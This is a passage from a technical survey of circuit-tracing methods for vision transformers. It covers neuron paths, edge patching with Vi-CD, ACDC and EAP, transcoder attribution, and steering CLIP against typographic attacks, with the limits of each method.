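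$$\mathrm{JAS} = \sum_{n} \bar w_n \int_0^1 \sum_{l} \frac{\partial F(\alpha \bar w_1,\dots,\alpha \bar w_N)}{\partial w_l}\,d\alpha.$$

The search is greedy. It picks the highest-scoring neuron in the first block, keeps it, then picks the neuron in the second block that gives the highest score together with the first, and so on to the last block.

This score lacks additive completeness because it multiplies each neuron's activation by every chosen neuron's gradient, not just its own. Two neurons with activations of 1 and 3 and constant gradients of 2 and 1 should contribute $2 + 3 = 5$ together, but the formula gives $(1+3)\times(2+1) = 12$. In the largest model, the average score was 1.0086, although a probability can't change by more than 1. The score is therefore useful for ranking sets of neurons but not for measuring their share of the output.

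The formula also doesn't measure a signal that travels through the chosen neurons. Taken literally, it fixes all of their activations, so changing the first neuron can't affect the second. The first neuron's gradient then covers only the routes to the output that avoid the other chosen neurons. The result is a set with one neuron per layer, whereas a path contribution measures the effect that passes through all of them in turn.

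The sets clearly affect predictions. Wang and colleagues zeroed the chosen neurons for each image in the ImageNet validation set and compared their method with two others, one that takes the most active neuron in each layer and one that adapts the greedy search used for BERT. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Most active neurons | Adapted BERT search | Joint score |
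|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 |
| ViT-B/32 | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 |
| ViT-L/32 | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 |
| MAE-B/16 | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 |

In ViT-B/16 this removes 12 of 36,864 neurons, so even a drop of 2.4 points is notable. Accuracy dropped much more in MAE-B/16, which has the same structure but first learned to fill in hidden parts of images. This shows that dependence on a few neurons varies a lot with training. Doubling the neurons' activations raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points, but this can't be used to improve the classifier, because the search for these neurons uses each image's correct label.

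The comparison tests how much the neurons matter but doesn't test whether they form a path. Setting a neuron to zero blocks every route through it, so the comparison favours a score designed for sets of neurons over one designed for a single chain.

Images of the same class often led to the same neurons, and similar classes had similar sets. Wang and colleagues used this to prune the MLP blocks. For each class, they found the five neurons per layer that appeared most often on 40 images, then set all other MLP neurons to zero and tested the model on the remaining ten images. Accuracy was 54.1 per cent, compared with 53.2 per cent when they kept the most active neurons instead. The small difference suggests that the joint score is little better than activation for choosing which neurons to keep. The test also used a different set of neurons for each class, so the choice of neurons may itself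 have given the model information about the correct class.

### What a single path leaves out

The strongest path in the small network, from $p$ through $a$, contributes +4 to an output of 2. Shown alone, it would suggest that $p$ is twice as effective as it is and omit the inhibition through $c$ that lowers the total. Even a correctly measured path can be misleading when shown without the paths that oppose it.

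A greedy search may also miss the strongest path. Lu and colleagues' method for the transformer language model BERT starts with all paths from a word to the output. It picks the unit in the first layer whose paths have the largest sum, then repeats this in the next layer among the remaining paths. If one unit has paths of +3 and +3 and another has paths of +10 and −9, the method picks the first unit and misses the +10 path. The paths it found in BERT had more influence than nearly all of 1,000 random alternatives, but almost any sensible method would pass that test.

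A path with one unit per layer, where each unit is a whole word position, carried between 22 and 33 per cent of the positive influence on tests of grammar and 7 per cent on judging whether a sentence expressed positive or negative sentiment. The shares fell further when the path also specified which attention head or skip connection it used. Three-quarters of these additional units were skip connections, so the model passed the signal along unchanged for much of a typical path.

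The BERT experiments also tested how much following paths helps. The researchers kept only the units that the search had found for all helpful words and set the rest to zero, which left the model with 96 to 100 per cent accuracy. They then chose units layer by layer according to each one's total contribution, without considering paths. This was nearly as good on six of the seven tasks, with 88 to 95 per cent accuracy, but gave only 71 per cent on the other.

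Adding more paths helps, though the number needed can be very large. In the digit classifier with 1.6 billion paths, fewer than 0.1 per cent of them accounted for half of the output, compared with about 1 per cent of the edges in a layer and nearly 10 per cent of the neurons. Liu and colleagues describe the paths as the sparsest of the three, which is true as a proportion, but 0.1 per cent of the paths is 1.6 million, while 10 per cent of a layer is 13 neurons. Nobody could read an explanation with a million paths, so they have to be grouped. In the retina model, three of the 256 channel paths were enough to approximate one cell's receptive field at one moment (a correlation of 0.95). But each channel path sums over many positions, so opposing effects at different positions can cancel out.

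## Tracing connections between attention heads and MLP blocks

A vision transformer has far fewer paths to examine if each attention head and each MLP block counts as a single unit. ViT-B/16 has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, few enough for a computer to test every connection between them by intervention. Researchers developed this approach for language models, and in April 2026 Żukowska and colleagues adapted it to image models as Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD).

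### Edges that skip layers

Because of the residual stream, a neuron's direct predecessors in a transformer can be in any earlier block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that this links any two layers directly through what they call virtual weights. For an MLP neuron $m$ and a neuron $n$ in a later block, the virtual weight is

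$$W_{m\to n} = w^{\text{in}}_n\cdot w^{\text{out}}_m,$$

where $w^{\text{out}}_m$ is the vector that $m$ adds to the stream when its activation is 1, and $w^{\text{in}}_n$ holds the input weights of $n$. The formula leaves out the rescaling that the model applies before each component.

Even when a virtual weight is large, another component may cancel the signal it carries. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads delete information by reading it from the residual stream and writing its negative. If the third block adds a wheel signal and the sixth block removes it, the ninth block receives two contributions that cancel. A circuit that includes the edge from the third block to the ninth but omits the edge from the sixth to the ninth would deliver a wheel signal that the full model suppresses.

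### Thousands of neurons in one node

Each MLP block in ViT-B/16 has 3,072 neurons, so an edge between two blocks represents more than nine million pairs of neurons. A circuit includes either all of these pairs or none. If one block contains both a wheel detector and a sky detector, their signals travel along the same edges, and the circuit can't show which a later block uses. Cutting an edge also disrupts a polysemantic neuron's other functions unless they use different edges.

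The influential neuron paths of Wang and colleagues have the opposite weakness, since they identify single neurons but don't test the connections between them. Żukowska and colleagues suggest combining the two levels by looking for the neurons that carry the signal along each edge. Learned features, such as those of transcoders, also provide finer units.

An attention head compares vectors called queries and keys to determine which patches to draw on, and uses a third set, the values, to determine what to copy from them. Studies of language models therefore often treat the queries, keys and values as separate inputs to each head, so that a circuit can show whether an earlier component affects where the head attends or what it copies.

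Vi-CD drops this distinction to save computation. It adds one attention-input node per block, which receives all incoming edges for the block's 12 heads. Each head keeps its own outgoing edges. This doesn't change the full model's output, but it limits which circuits the method can find. If only one head in a block uses the output of an earlier MLP, the circuit must still send that output to all 12.

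The number of candidate edges follows from the layout. With blocks numbered from 0 to 11, the attention heads in block $\ell$ can receive the input and the outputs of $13\ell$ earlier components, which gives

$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{11}(1+13\ell) = 870$$

edges when the heads share an input. Each MLP block also receives its own block's 12 heads, for a total of 1,014 edges, and the logits receive 157.

| Edges into | Shared attention input | One input per head | Separate queries, keys and values |
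|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 870 | 10,440 | 31,320 |
| MLP blocks | 1,014 | 1,014 | 1,014 |
| Logits | 157 | 157 | 157 |
| Total | 2,041 | 11,611 | 32,491 |

The last total matches the figure for GPT-2 small in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). GPT-2 small is a language model that also has 12 layers of 12 heads. Żukowska and colleagues don't give a total for their own graph. They say that the shared node reduces the number of edges by a factor of about 12, the number of heads, but that holds only for the edges into attention. The whole graph has 5.7 times fewer edges than a graph with one input per head, and 16 times fewer than a graph with three.

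### Patching activations along an edge

Vi-CD builds a circuit for one class, such as zebras, in six steps:

1. Take 128 images of the class that the model classifies correctly.
2. Pair each image with a copy in which the object is missing and a generated background fills the gap.
3. Run the model on the altered copies and store every component's output.
4. Run the model on the original images, but replace the signal along one edge with the stored one.
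5. If the zebra logit hardly falls, leave that edge altered for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the other edges. The edges that still carry the original signal at the end are the circuit.

The altered copies come from *ForAug* (2025), a dataset that other researchers made to train classifiers to rely less on backgrounds. Zero ablation can put a model into a state that no real image would produce. Replacing activations with those from a similar image avoids this problem.

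For a partly pruned circuit, the input to component $v$ is

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_u \big(i_{uv}\,r_u + (1-i_{uv})\,\tilde r_u\big),$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't, and $\tilde r_u$ is the output of $u$ on the altered image. Hanna and colleagues stress that $r_u$ is not a stored value from the original image. It is the output that $u$ computes during the patched run, from inputs that may themselves be partly altered. If none of the edges into $u$ is in the circuit, $r_u$ equals $\tilde r_u$, and including the edges out of $u$ makes no difference. Strong edges that don't join up therefore can't pass the test, unlike the disconnected sets that passed in Dhawan's fly model.

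### Pruning one edge at a time

The pruning procedure comes from ACDC, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input, testing every edge into each component. In GPT-2 small, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges for a task that involves completing a date range with a later year. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

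ACDC measures the effect of removing an edge by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's whole output distributions before and after the removal. Vi-CD uses the change in the target logit because it relates more directly to the classification. KL divergence rises whenever the output distribution changes, but a criterion that keeps only edges whose removal lowers the target logit will also discard edges that suppress it. A circuit found this way can omit inhibition, as the circuits of Kwon and colleagues do.

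Testing edges in sequence can reveal backup routes that separate tests miss. The small network from earlier sections outputs 2 if $p$, $q$ or both are 1. Suppose both are 1 in the original input and 0 in the altered one. Replacing everything that either $p$ or $q$ alone sends leaves $t$ at 2, so neither input seems to matter when tested separately. A sequential search that starts with $p$ removes it, then keeps $q$ because removing both would lower $t$ to 0. A search that starts with $q$ keeps $p$ instead. Both circuits reproduce the output but share no input edges.

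Conmy and colleagues found that the order of testing affected the result in one of their experiments. A sequential search can therefore find a sufficient circuit without showing that it is the only one.

### Estimating every edge at once

Vi-CD has to patch each edge at least once. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates the effects of all edges from two forward passes, one on each version of the input, and one backward pass. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score an edge as

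$$s_{u\to v} = (\tilde r_u - r_u)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\mathrm{in}_v},$$

where $L$ is the quantity of interest, such as a class logit. This is activation times gradient with the altered activation as the baseline. The circuit then consists of the edges with the largest absolute scores.

On three language tasks, Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC by how well each recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand. EAP did better on two, but its scores were inaccurate estimates of the effects of patching. On the third task, which used a small model, the scores correlated only weakly with the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most of the edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

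EAP fails if $L$ is the KL divergence from the original output. That divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so every gradient is zero. The integrated-gradient variant, EAP-IG, avoids this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the original and altered inputs. Hanna and colleagues, who introduced it, found that five blends were enough.

Blending does not solve the problem of backup routes. In the small network, the gradients are the same at every blend of the two inputs, so EAP and EAP-IG both predict that replacing $p$ would lower $t$ by 2, although $t$ would not change. The blends always change $p$ and $q$ together, so they never include the case where one is present and the other is absent.

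Hanna and colleagues compared the two methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. When both used the same task measure, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The difference was large for subject-verb agreement, where EAP's circuits did not work at all until they had 1,000 edges. Many of the edges that EAP ranked highest came from heads with no incoming edges in the circuit. When the researchers removed these dead ends, nothing remained of the circuits with 100 and 200 edges, another case of strong pairs failing to form a circuit. EAP had missed the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which the other methods ranked highly.

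EAP-IG is not always a good substitute for patching. When researchers scored edges by the difference between two names' logits, its circuits recovered only about 60 per cent of the model's performance on a task that asks which of two people received an object. Circuits based on actual patching soon passed 80 per cent.

### Circuits with a tenth of the edges

Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD with EAP, EAP-IG and random pruning on two models, a ViT-B trained on ImageNet and the image encoder of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. All methods used the same graph. The researchers measured faithfulness as the model's accuracy on images of the target class when only the circuit's edges carried the original signal.

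In ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits kept nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10 per cent of the edges, or about 200 of the 2,041. EAP-IG needed roughly ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, and using ten blends instead of three made little difference. EAP was barely better than random pruning. Vi-CD also had a large advantage in OpenCLIP.

The result is strong evidence that EAP's rankings don't transfer well to these models, but it doesn't show why Vi-CD does better. Vi-CD measures real effects instead of estimating them, and it tests each edge with the previously removed edges already altered, much as in the final test. Scoring every edge once by real patching would separate these two advantages. Hanna and colleagues did this in GPT-2, and the circuits were not always more faithful than EAP-IG's. The repeated testing may therefore account for much of Vi-CD's advantage.

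*Readout is not Recovery* (2026) reports another weakness of EAP, in a vision-language model that gives the coordinates of partly hidden objects. Intervening on the edges that EAP ranked highest for the coordinate output lowered a detection score by 0.063, less than the 0.134 drop from intervening on random edges. The top-ranked edges were specific to that output, but they left out many that detection depended on. Only 27 of the 100 examples were suitable for scoring, so the comparison is small.

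Accuracy on the target class is also a lenient measure of faithfulness. Every test image for the zebra circuit shows a zebra, so a circuit that made the model output "zebra" for any image would score perfectly. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits for two classes and testing them on images of both. They report that the merged circuits could tell the classes apart without further training, which two circuits with fixed outputs could not have done.

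The researchers set the pruning threshold separately for each class, aiming for the smallest circuit that kept more than 80 per cent of the model's performance. The thresholds for ViT-B ranged from 0.016 to 0.072. The researchers describe extracting circuits for every ImageNet class but list thresholds for only 20, nine of which are dogs. It is less clear how well Vi-CD works without this tuning.

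### Similar classes and repeated runs

Żukowska and colleagues compared circuits using Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In OpenCLIP, the circuit for Pembroke corgis was much more similar to the one for Cardigan corgis than to those for revolvers or tench, a kind of fish. The revolver circuit was most similar to those for rifles and assault rifles. One would expect these patterns if the circuits reflect how the model recognises objects.

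However, much of each circuit is not specific to its class. The researchers also traced circuits for telling two classes apart, and most of the edges in these also appeared in the circuits for both classes. This comparison somewhat overstates the overlap because it counts an edge as belonging to a class if any of that class's repeated runs included it.

Repeating the search gives a different circuit each time. The researchers traced 20 circuits per class, each from a different sample of 128 images, and found similarities of 0.6 to 0.8 between circuits for the same class. Two circuits of equal size with these similarities share 75 to 89 per cent of their edges. About a third of the edges (34.5 per cent) appeared in at least nine runs out of ten.

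Edges from attention heads to later attention inputs and MLP blocks were the least stable, and most of them appeared in fewer than half of the runs. These two types make up 1,728 of the 2,041 candidate edges. Edges from the input and the MLP blocks were more stable, but there are only 169 of them.

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy, since several overlapping circuits can do the same job, as in the small network. They suggest that circuit discovery should produce a distribution of plausible circuits instead of a single answer. But they also found that the circuits became steadily more similar as the number of images per run rose from 8 to 128, so some of the variation is probably sampling noise. An edge whose effect is close to the threshold will pass on one set of images and fail on another, even if there is no backup route. Repeating the search on the same images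 with the edges in a different order would help separate redundancy from sampling noise. Some recent methods guarantee stability for circuits of neurons, but not for circuits of edges.

### What inpainting changes

All of these methods depend on the altered images, because an edge can matter only if its signal differs between the two versions. In language models, the change can be as small as replacing "keys" with "key", which alters little besides the number of the subject. Removing a zebra from a photograph, however, removes its stripes, shape, colour, size and position at once. The circuit then shows where information about the zebra travels, but not which of these properties that information describes. Comparing the zebra with a plain horse in the same pose would isolate the stripes, though such pairs are harder to make.

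Inpainting can also leave evidence of the object behind, such as a shadow or reflection, and edges that carry this signal will then seem less important. The filled area may contain grass, furniture or slight distortions that the model responds to. Hesse and colleagues found that features of a related class suppress some channels, so a fill could lower the target logit by adding a feature as well as by removing the object.

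The background is a different problem because both versions contain it. Suppose a model recognises garbage trucks partly by the street. Edges that carry only information about the street have the same signal in both versions, so Vi-CD prunes them. Żukowska and colleagues consider this an advantage because it keeps misleading background correlations out of the circuit. But someone checking whether the model relies on the street wouldn't see that reliance in the circuit.

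The pruned edges also still carry the street's signal during the faithfulness test, so the model combines information about the truck from the circuit with information about the street from all the other edges. A circuit can therefore pass without containing everything the model needs, much as average currents helped small circuits to pass in Dhawan's experiment. The street's signal alone doesn't explain Vi-CD's results, because random circuits received it too and had low accuracy until they were much larger. Still, the 10 per cent figure describes the edges that carry the object, and the model may need more edges to recognise the image.

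In language models, the same search on the same network can find very different circuits depending on which replacement activations it uses. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers that other researchers had built to run known algorithms. ACDC recovered the known circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but poorly when it used activations from altered inputs. Zeros suited those models but might not suit an image classifier. For Vi-CD, one could compare circuits from two inpainting programs, or keep the object and change the background to find the edges that carry information about the background.

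### Steering against misleading text

Żukowska and colleagues also tested whether their circuits could correct a model's mistakes. CLIP models are vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which words written in a picture make the model misclassify it. To trace the attack, they reversed the usual roles, using the picture with text as the original and the same picture without text as the altered version. The resulting circuit consists of the edges that carry the text's influence. The researchers did this for 13 words that often misled OpenCLIP, including "orange", "espresso" and "ambulance".

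For each component $j$ that sends a signal along the circuit, they computed a direction $v_j$, the average difference between its scaled outputs with and without text. During classification, they reduced the part of the output $h$ that pointed in this direction:

$$h^{\text{steered}} = h - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h\cdot v_j}{\|v_j\|^2}\right)v_j.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes that part entirely. The ReLU leaves outputs unchanged if they point the opposite way. The table shows the percentages before and after steering.

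| Text overlay | Attack succeeds | Accuracy with text | Accuracy without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large text | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Many small texts | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| Text along the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

The researchers report the steering strength at which successful attacks fell by 90 per cent, so the size of that fall is less informative than the accompanying loss of accuracy on pictures without text. Accuracy fell by little more than one percentage point for the first two kinds of overlay, but by seven points for text along the border.

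Steering the same number of randomly chosen edges reduced attacks much less. When the researchers chose only edges from outside the circuit, attacks did not become rarer until the model's general performance had become much worse, and at some settings they became more common. The circuit evidently contains edges that are particularly important for the text's influence.

The second steering test had a less clear result. The RoCOCO benchmark adds words for dangerous things to captions and measures how often a model wrongly matches those captions to harmless images. Steering with the circuit for rifles reduced this rate from 11.68 to 4.86 per cent, and the circuits for assault rifles and revolvers reduced it to 5.15 and 5.69 per cent. But steering with random edges also reduced it to about 9 per cent, roughly two-fifths of the improvement from the rifle circuit. The model also became slightly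 better at ranking the correct caption first, though random edges produced part of this gain.

The steering results, which Żukowska and colleagues regard as causal validation of their circuits, show that the circuits contain edges through which one can change the behaviour. However, a circuit with many unnecessary edges could work just as well. Steering only the early layers prevented most attacks, so the later edges could be wrong without affecting the outcome. The method also computes one direction for each sending component and uses it for all of that component's edges. The success of steering is therefore better evidence about which components carry the text than about where each one sends it.

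Rajaram and colleagues also made CLIP less easily misled by text, using a circuit of neurons with no edges between heads and blocks. The two studies used different images and interventions, so their figures aren't comparable. Both interventions worked, even though the two circuits describe the model in very different ways.

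## Replacing neurons with learned features

A polysemantic neuron makes a traced circuit unclear because the edge into it may serve one feature and the edge out of it another. Suppose two neurons in a residual stream together represent both cars and cats. A car sets them to 0.6 and 0.8, a cat sets them to 0.8 and −0.6, and a clearer picture scales both values up by the same factor. A later cat unit has weights of 0.8 and −0.6, so it responds to cats but not to cars. On a clear photograph of a car, the neurons might be 3 and 4, contributing +2.4 and −2.4 to the cat unit, which stays at 0. Tracing through neurons would produce two strong edges from car evidence to the cat unit, although the unit receives no net signal. If the circuit's units were the two patterns instead of the two neurons, the car pattern would contribute zero and the false edges would disappear.

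Researchers train a second model to find the patterns, then trace connections between them. Splitting each neuron by its predecessors, as PURE does, would not help here because each pattern involves both neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector of activations $x$ as a few active features from a large set. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses a common version:

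$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The feature's row in $W_{\text{enc}}$, called its encoder vector, determines when the feature is active. Its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its decoder vector, is the pattern the feature represents. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction $\hat x$ as close as possible to $x$.

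The features are easier to understand than the neurons they replace. In a blind test on a vision transformer, raters looked at images that activated randomly chosen features and neurons, and judged whether each had a recognisable meaning. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features more interpretable at every layer. Features in the middle layers, such as those for vanishing points or the gap between two objects, were the hardest to interpret.

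A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one place in the network, but it doesn't explain how one layer's features produce the next layer's. Between them lies an MLP block with thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. A transcoder replaces that block with a sparse version:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

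The formula looks much the same, but $x$ is now the MLP's input, and $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is trained to approximate the MLP's output. Each feature reads directly from the residual stream and writes directly back to it, so only one nonlinear step separates its input from its output. The change doesn't seem to increase the error much. *DifFRACT* compared matching transcoders and sparse autoencoders at three depths of an image generator, and the transcoders had about the same error or slightly less for the same number of active features.

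### Attribution between two features

The score for an edge between two transcoder features is again activation times gradient, but the gradient is computed with part of the model frozen. A source feature $s$ with activation $z_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$ adds $z_s d_s$ to the residual stream. A target feature $t$ in a later block has the pre-ReLU value $h_t = e_t^{\top}x_t + b_t$, where $e_t$ is its encoder vector and $x_t$ is the input to its block.

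On the way from $s$ to $t$, the signal passes attention heads, normalisation steps and other MLP blocks. Tracing keeps three things at the values they have on the current input:

- **Attention patterns.** Each head continues to draw on the same patches in the same proportions, so its output is a linear function of the stream.
- **Normalisation.** Before a component reads a vector, the model divides the vector by a measure of its spread. Tracing treats this divisor as a constant.
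- **Active features.** The set of active features stays the same, and the gradient doesn't pass through the MLP blocks in between. If the source affects the target by way of another feature, that influence appears as two separate edges.

The signal now reaches the target multiplied by a fixed matrix $J_{s\to t}$, so the attribution is

$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\;e_t^{\top}\,J_{s\to t}\,d_s.$$

For example, let $z_s = 2$, $d_s = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $e_t = (1, 0.5)$. If the signal travels along the stream unchanged, the attribution is $2 \times (0.6 + 0.4) = 2$. If a frozen attention head subtracts a quarter of the signal, the attribution is 1.5. The factor multiplying $z_s$ is a virtual weight like the one Elhage and colleagues defined between neurons, except that it includes routes through attention.

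In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to Gemma-3-4b-it, a four-billion-parameter Google model that answers questions about images. They trained a transcoder for each of the 34 MLP blocks in the language part of the model. Each transcoder has about 164,000 features, 64 for each of the stream's 2,560 dimensions, of which 48 can be active at a time. A separate image encoder turns the picture into 256 vectors for the language part. The researchers trace circuits back to these vectors but not to the pixels, and they use the encoder's attention to estimate which part of the picture each vector describes.

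### An exact sum for a substitute model

Because transcoders imitate the MLP blocks imperfectly, these methods store the difference, $\varepsilon = \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)$, and add it back as an error node. The substitute then gives the same output as the original on the current input, and the target's value is an exact sum:

$$h_t = \text{constant} + \sum_{\text{features}} A_{s\to t} + \sum_{\text{errors}} A_{\varepsilon\to t} + \sum_{\text{inputs}} A_{r\to t}.$$

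This additive completeness holds however poor the features are. A transcoder that always returned zero would also give an exact sum, because each MLP block's whole output would be counted as error. The useful figure is the share of the sum that features account for. In *DifFRACT*'s finished graphs, this share is 84 per cent when the target belongs to the text part of the generator, but only 46 per cent when it belongs to the image part. In the image graphs, error nodes account for another 30 per cent and the input for 12 per cent, and simplifying the graph loses the rest.

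The sum also describes the original model only at this input. If we remove a wheel feature, heads that attended to the wheel may attend to something else, the divisors change, and the original MLP blocks may respond differently from their transcoders. The attribution doesn't account for these changes, so it can show that a head carried information from one patch to another, but not why the head attended there.

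One way to test the features themselves is to replace the MLP blocks with transcoders and leave out the stored errors. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* for OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two vision transformers of about 86 million parameters each, using simple icons as images. The transcoders explained 92 per cent of the variance in OpenCLIP's MLP outputs and 98 per cent in DINOv2's. When transcoders replaced all 12 MLP blocks in OpenCLIP, its accuracy at naming the concept an icon stood for fell only from 74.3 to 72.9 per cent.

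However, these transcoders are not very sparse. Up to 1,024 features can be active for each patch in each layer, which is more than the 768 numbers in the vector they describe. A good reconstruction is therefore less surprising than it would be with 48 active features.

Replacement works less well in *DifFRACT*, which studies FLUX.1[schnell]. This image generator starts from random noise and removes it in four steps, running the same network each time. The network has separate streams for the text prompt and the image. The transcoders left 4 to 30 per cent of the variance unexplained in the image stream and about 1 per cent or less in the text stream. When transcoders replaced all 32 MLP blocks under study, the generator produced pictures with the same overall composition but different fine details. Before conversion to pixels, the original and new outputs had an average cosine similarity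 of 0.78, where 1 would mean the same direction.

Each transcoder also receives the current denoising step as an input, because the MLP blocks receive quite different activations at different steps. Without this input, text-stream transcoders had roughly twice the error in one layer and needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features in another.

### All edges into a target from one backward pass

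A feature in block 12 of FLUX (numbering from 0) could receive input from any of 49,152 features in each stream of 12 earlier blocks, at 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions. That makes about 900 million candidate edges. *DifFRACT* computes the attributions for all of them with a single backward pass, because every source acts on the target through the residual stream:

1. Run the model once on the prompt and store the activations, attention patterns, divisors and errors.
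2. Run one backward pass from the target's $h_t$ through the frozen model. This gives the gradient $g$ of $h_t$ with respect to the residual stream at every block and position.
3. For each source, multiply its activation by the match between its decoder vector and the gradient at the point where it writes to the stream.

With $\gamma$ for a set of gates by which FLUX scales each MLP output, the third step is

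$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\,(g\odot\gamma)^{\top}d_s,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A matrix multiplication does this for all the features of a layer at once. The same gradient gives the attributions of the errors and the inputs. Since attention in these blocks joins the two streams, it also gives the edges from words to image features.

The method explains the sum $h_t$ rather than the activation after the ReLU, so it also works for an inactive target. In the small network with $c$ raised to 4, activation times gradient gave only zeros, but explaining $h_t$ gives +2, +3 and −6, which shows that $c$ keeps $t$ off.

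One pass gives the edges into one target, and tracing the inputs to each source takes another pass. *DifFRACT* allows up to 1,000 passes per graph. It prioritizes the features with the largest influence on the target through the part of the graph already traced. It gathers the features it never expanded into additional error nodes, so most of their contribution stays in the sum. Raising the limit from 500 passes to 1,500 doubled the size of the finished graphs, but the rank correlation between the graphs and the effects of ablation in the original model rose only from 0.66 to 0.69. This correlation is respectable for a linear approximation, but many individual edges could still be wrong.

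The method then merges each feature's copies at different positions by summing their attributions, which reduces the number of nodes in image graphs about twelvefold. Opposite effects at different positions can cancel in the sum, as they do within a channel. The merged node records where the feature was active, but not where its effect was positive or negative. The graph also doesn't extend to the final image, because it covers only the first 16 of FLUX's 57 blocks.

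### Features in the residual stream

The residual replacement model avoids both attention and MLP blocks by placing a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer. Everything that reaches a later layer must pass through the stream, so edges between neighbouring layers are enough. The researchers trained autoencoders for three transformers of the same size (a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP and DINOv2) and chose ones that explained more than 85 per cent of the stream's variance.

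The score of an edge from feature $u$ to feature $v$ estimates how much $u$ affects the class logit $m$ by way of $v$:

$$I(u\to v) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}\,(u-u'),$$

where $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ across the dataset. The trace starts with the $k$ most important features in the last layer. In each earlier layer, it selects the $k$ features with the highest total score to the features already chosen, as in the backward sweep of Rajaram and colleagues. It averages each feature over all patches, so the circuit shows which features interact but not where.

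Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so the researchers corrected them with a method that removes or rescales some of the routes in the backward pass. In CLIP, this raised the circuits' faithfulness from 52 to 82 per cent, a larger gain than the improved tracing rule produced.

A circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple contains features for green in the first six layers, then for a round shape, then for round fruits, and finally one that responds only to Granny Smiths. Another circuit builds a curve detector from lines, and the lines from contrasts in colour, much as InceptionV1 does.

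Such circuits can look more like chains of reasoning than they are. Many features joined by strong edges also have similar decoder vectors, which suggests that the stream simply carried the same information forward, as ResNet-50's skip connections seem to do for channel 861. The method also can't distinguish new features produced by attention from those produced by an MLP block. In a circuit for a feature that marks the left side of objects, one node is the reconstruction error of an early layer, so part of the explanation is missing.

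### From fire to anger

Ding and colleagues used transcoders to study how a model recognises abstract ideas, which images can only show indirectly. For example, an icon for "angry" might show a red face and a flame. The researchers collected about 270,000 icons for 1,355 abstract words and traced circuits back from each word's score. They propose that the model first detects concrete things such as fire, then uses them as stand-ins for the abstract idea. They call this process metonymic grounding.

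The circuits mostly support this order. Features for colours and simple shapes dominate throughout, but the share of features for objects, written text and abstract ideas grows in later layers. When an icon contains the word itself, many paths in CLIP lead from simple shape features to text features. These paths are much weaker in DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

It is less certain that the objects stand in for the concepts. Annotators found a specific relation to the abstract word, such as fire for anger, in 75 per cent of the strong links on which they agreed, compared with 23 per cent when the researchers paired the features with the wrong words. But the method can only name a feature after something in the icon, and most things in an icon for anger are related to anger. Weakly connected features from the same icon would have been a better control.

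The tracing method also keeps only positive edges, so the circuits omit inhibition. The derivation reduces the virtual weight to the product of the decoder and encoder vectors. This product measures only the direct route along the stream, not what attention carries from one patch to another.

### Intervening on the features

To test their circuits, Ding and colleagues added random noise to the features on the strongest paths. At the highest noise level, the probability of the correct word fell by a factor of about 4 when they disturbed the fewest features and about 30 when they disturbed the most. Disturbing the same number of random features changed the probability by less than 1 per cent, but this is a weak comparison because about 95 per cent of all features are inactive on any given image.

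In the reverse test, the researchers kept only the circuit and disrupted everything else, and the model did no better than with a random set of features. Restoring the most active 4 per cent of the remaining features brought back 98 per cent of the original score. With a random circuit of the same size, the model did not recover even when they restored all the features outside the real circuit. The circuit is therefore necessary but far from sufficient. The average circuit has 162 of the model's 589,824 features, while the restored 4 per cent amounts to about 23,600 if it refers to all the rest.

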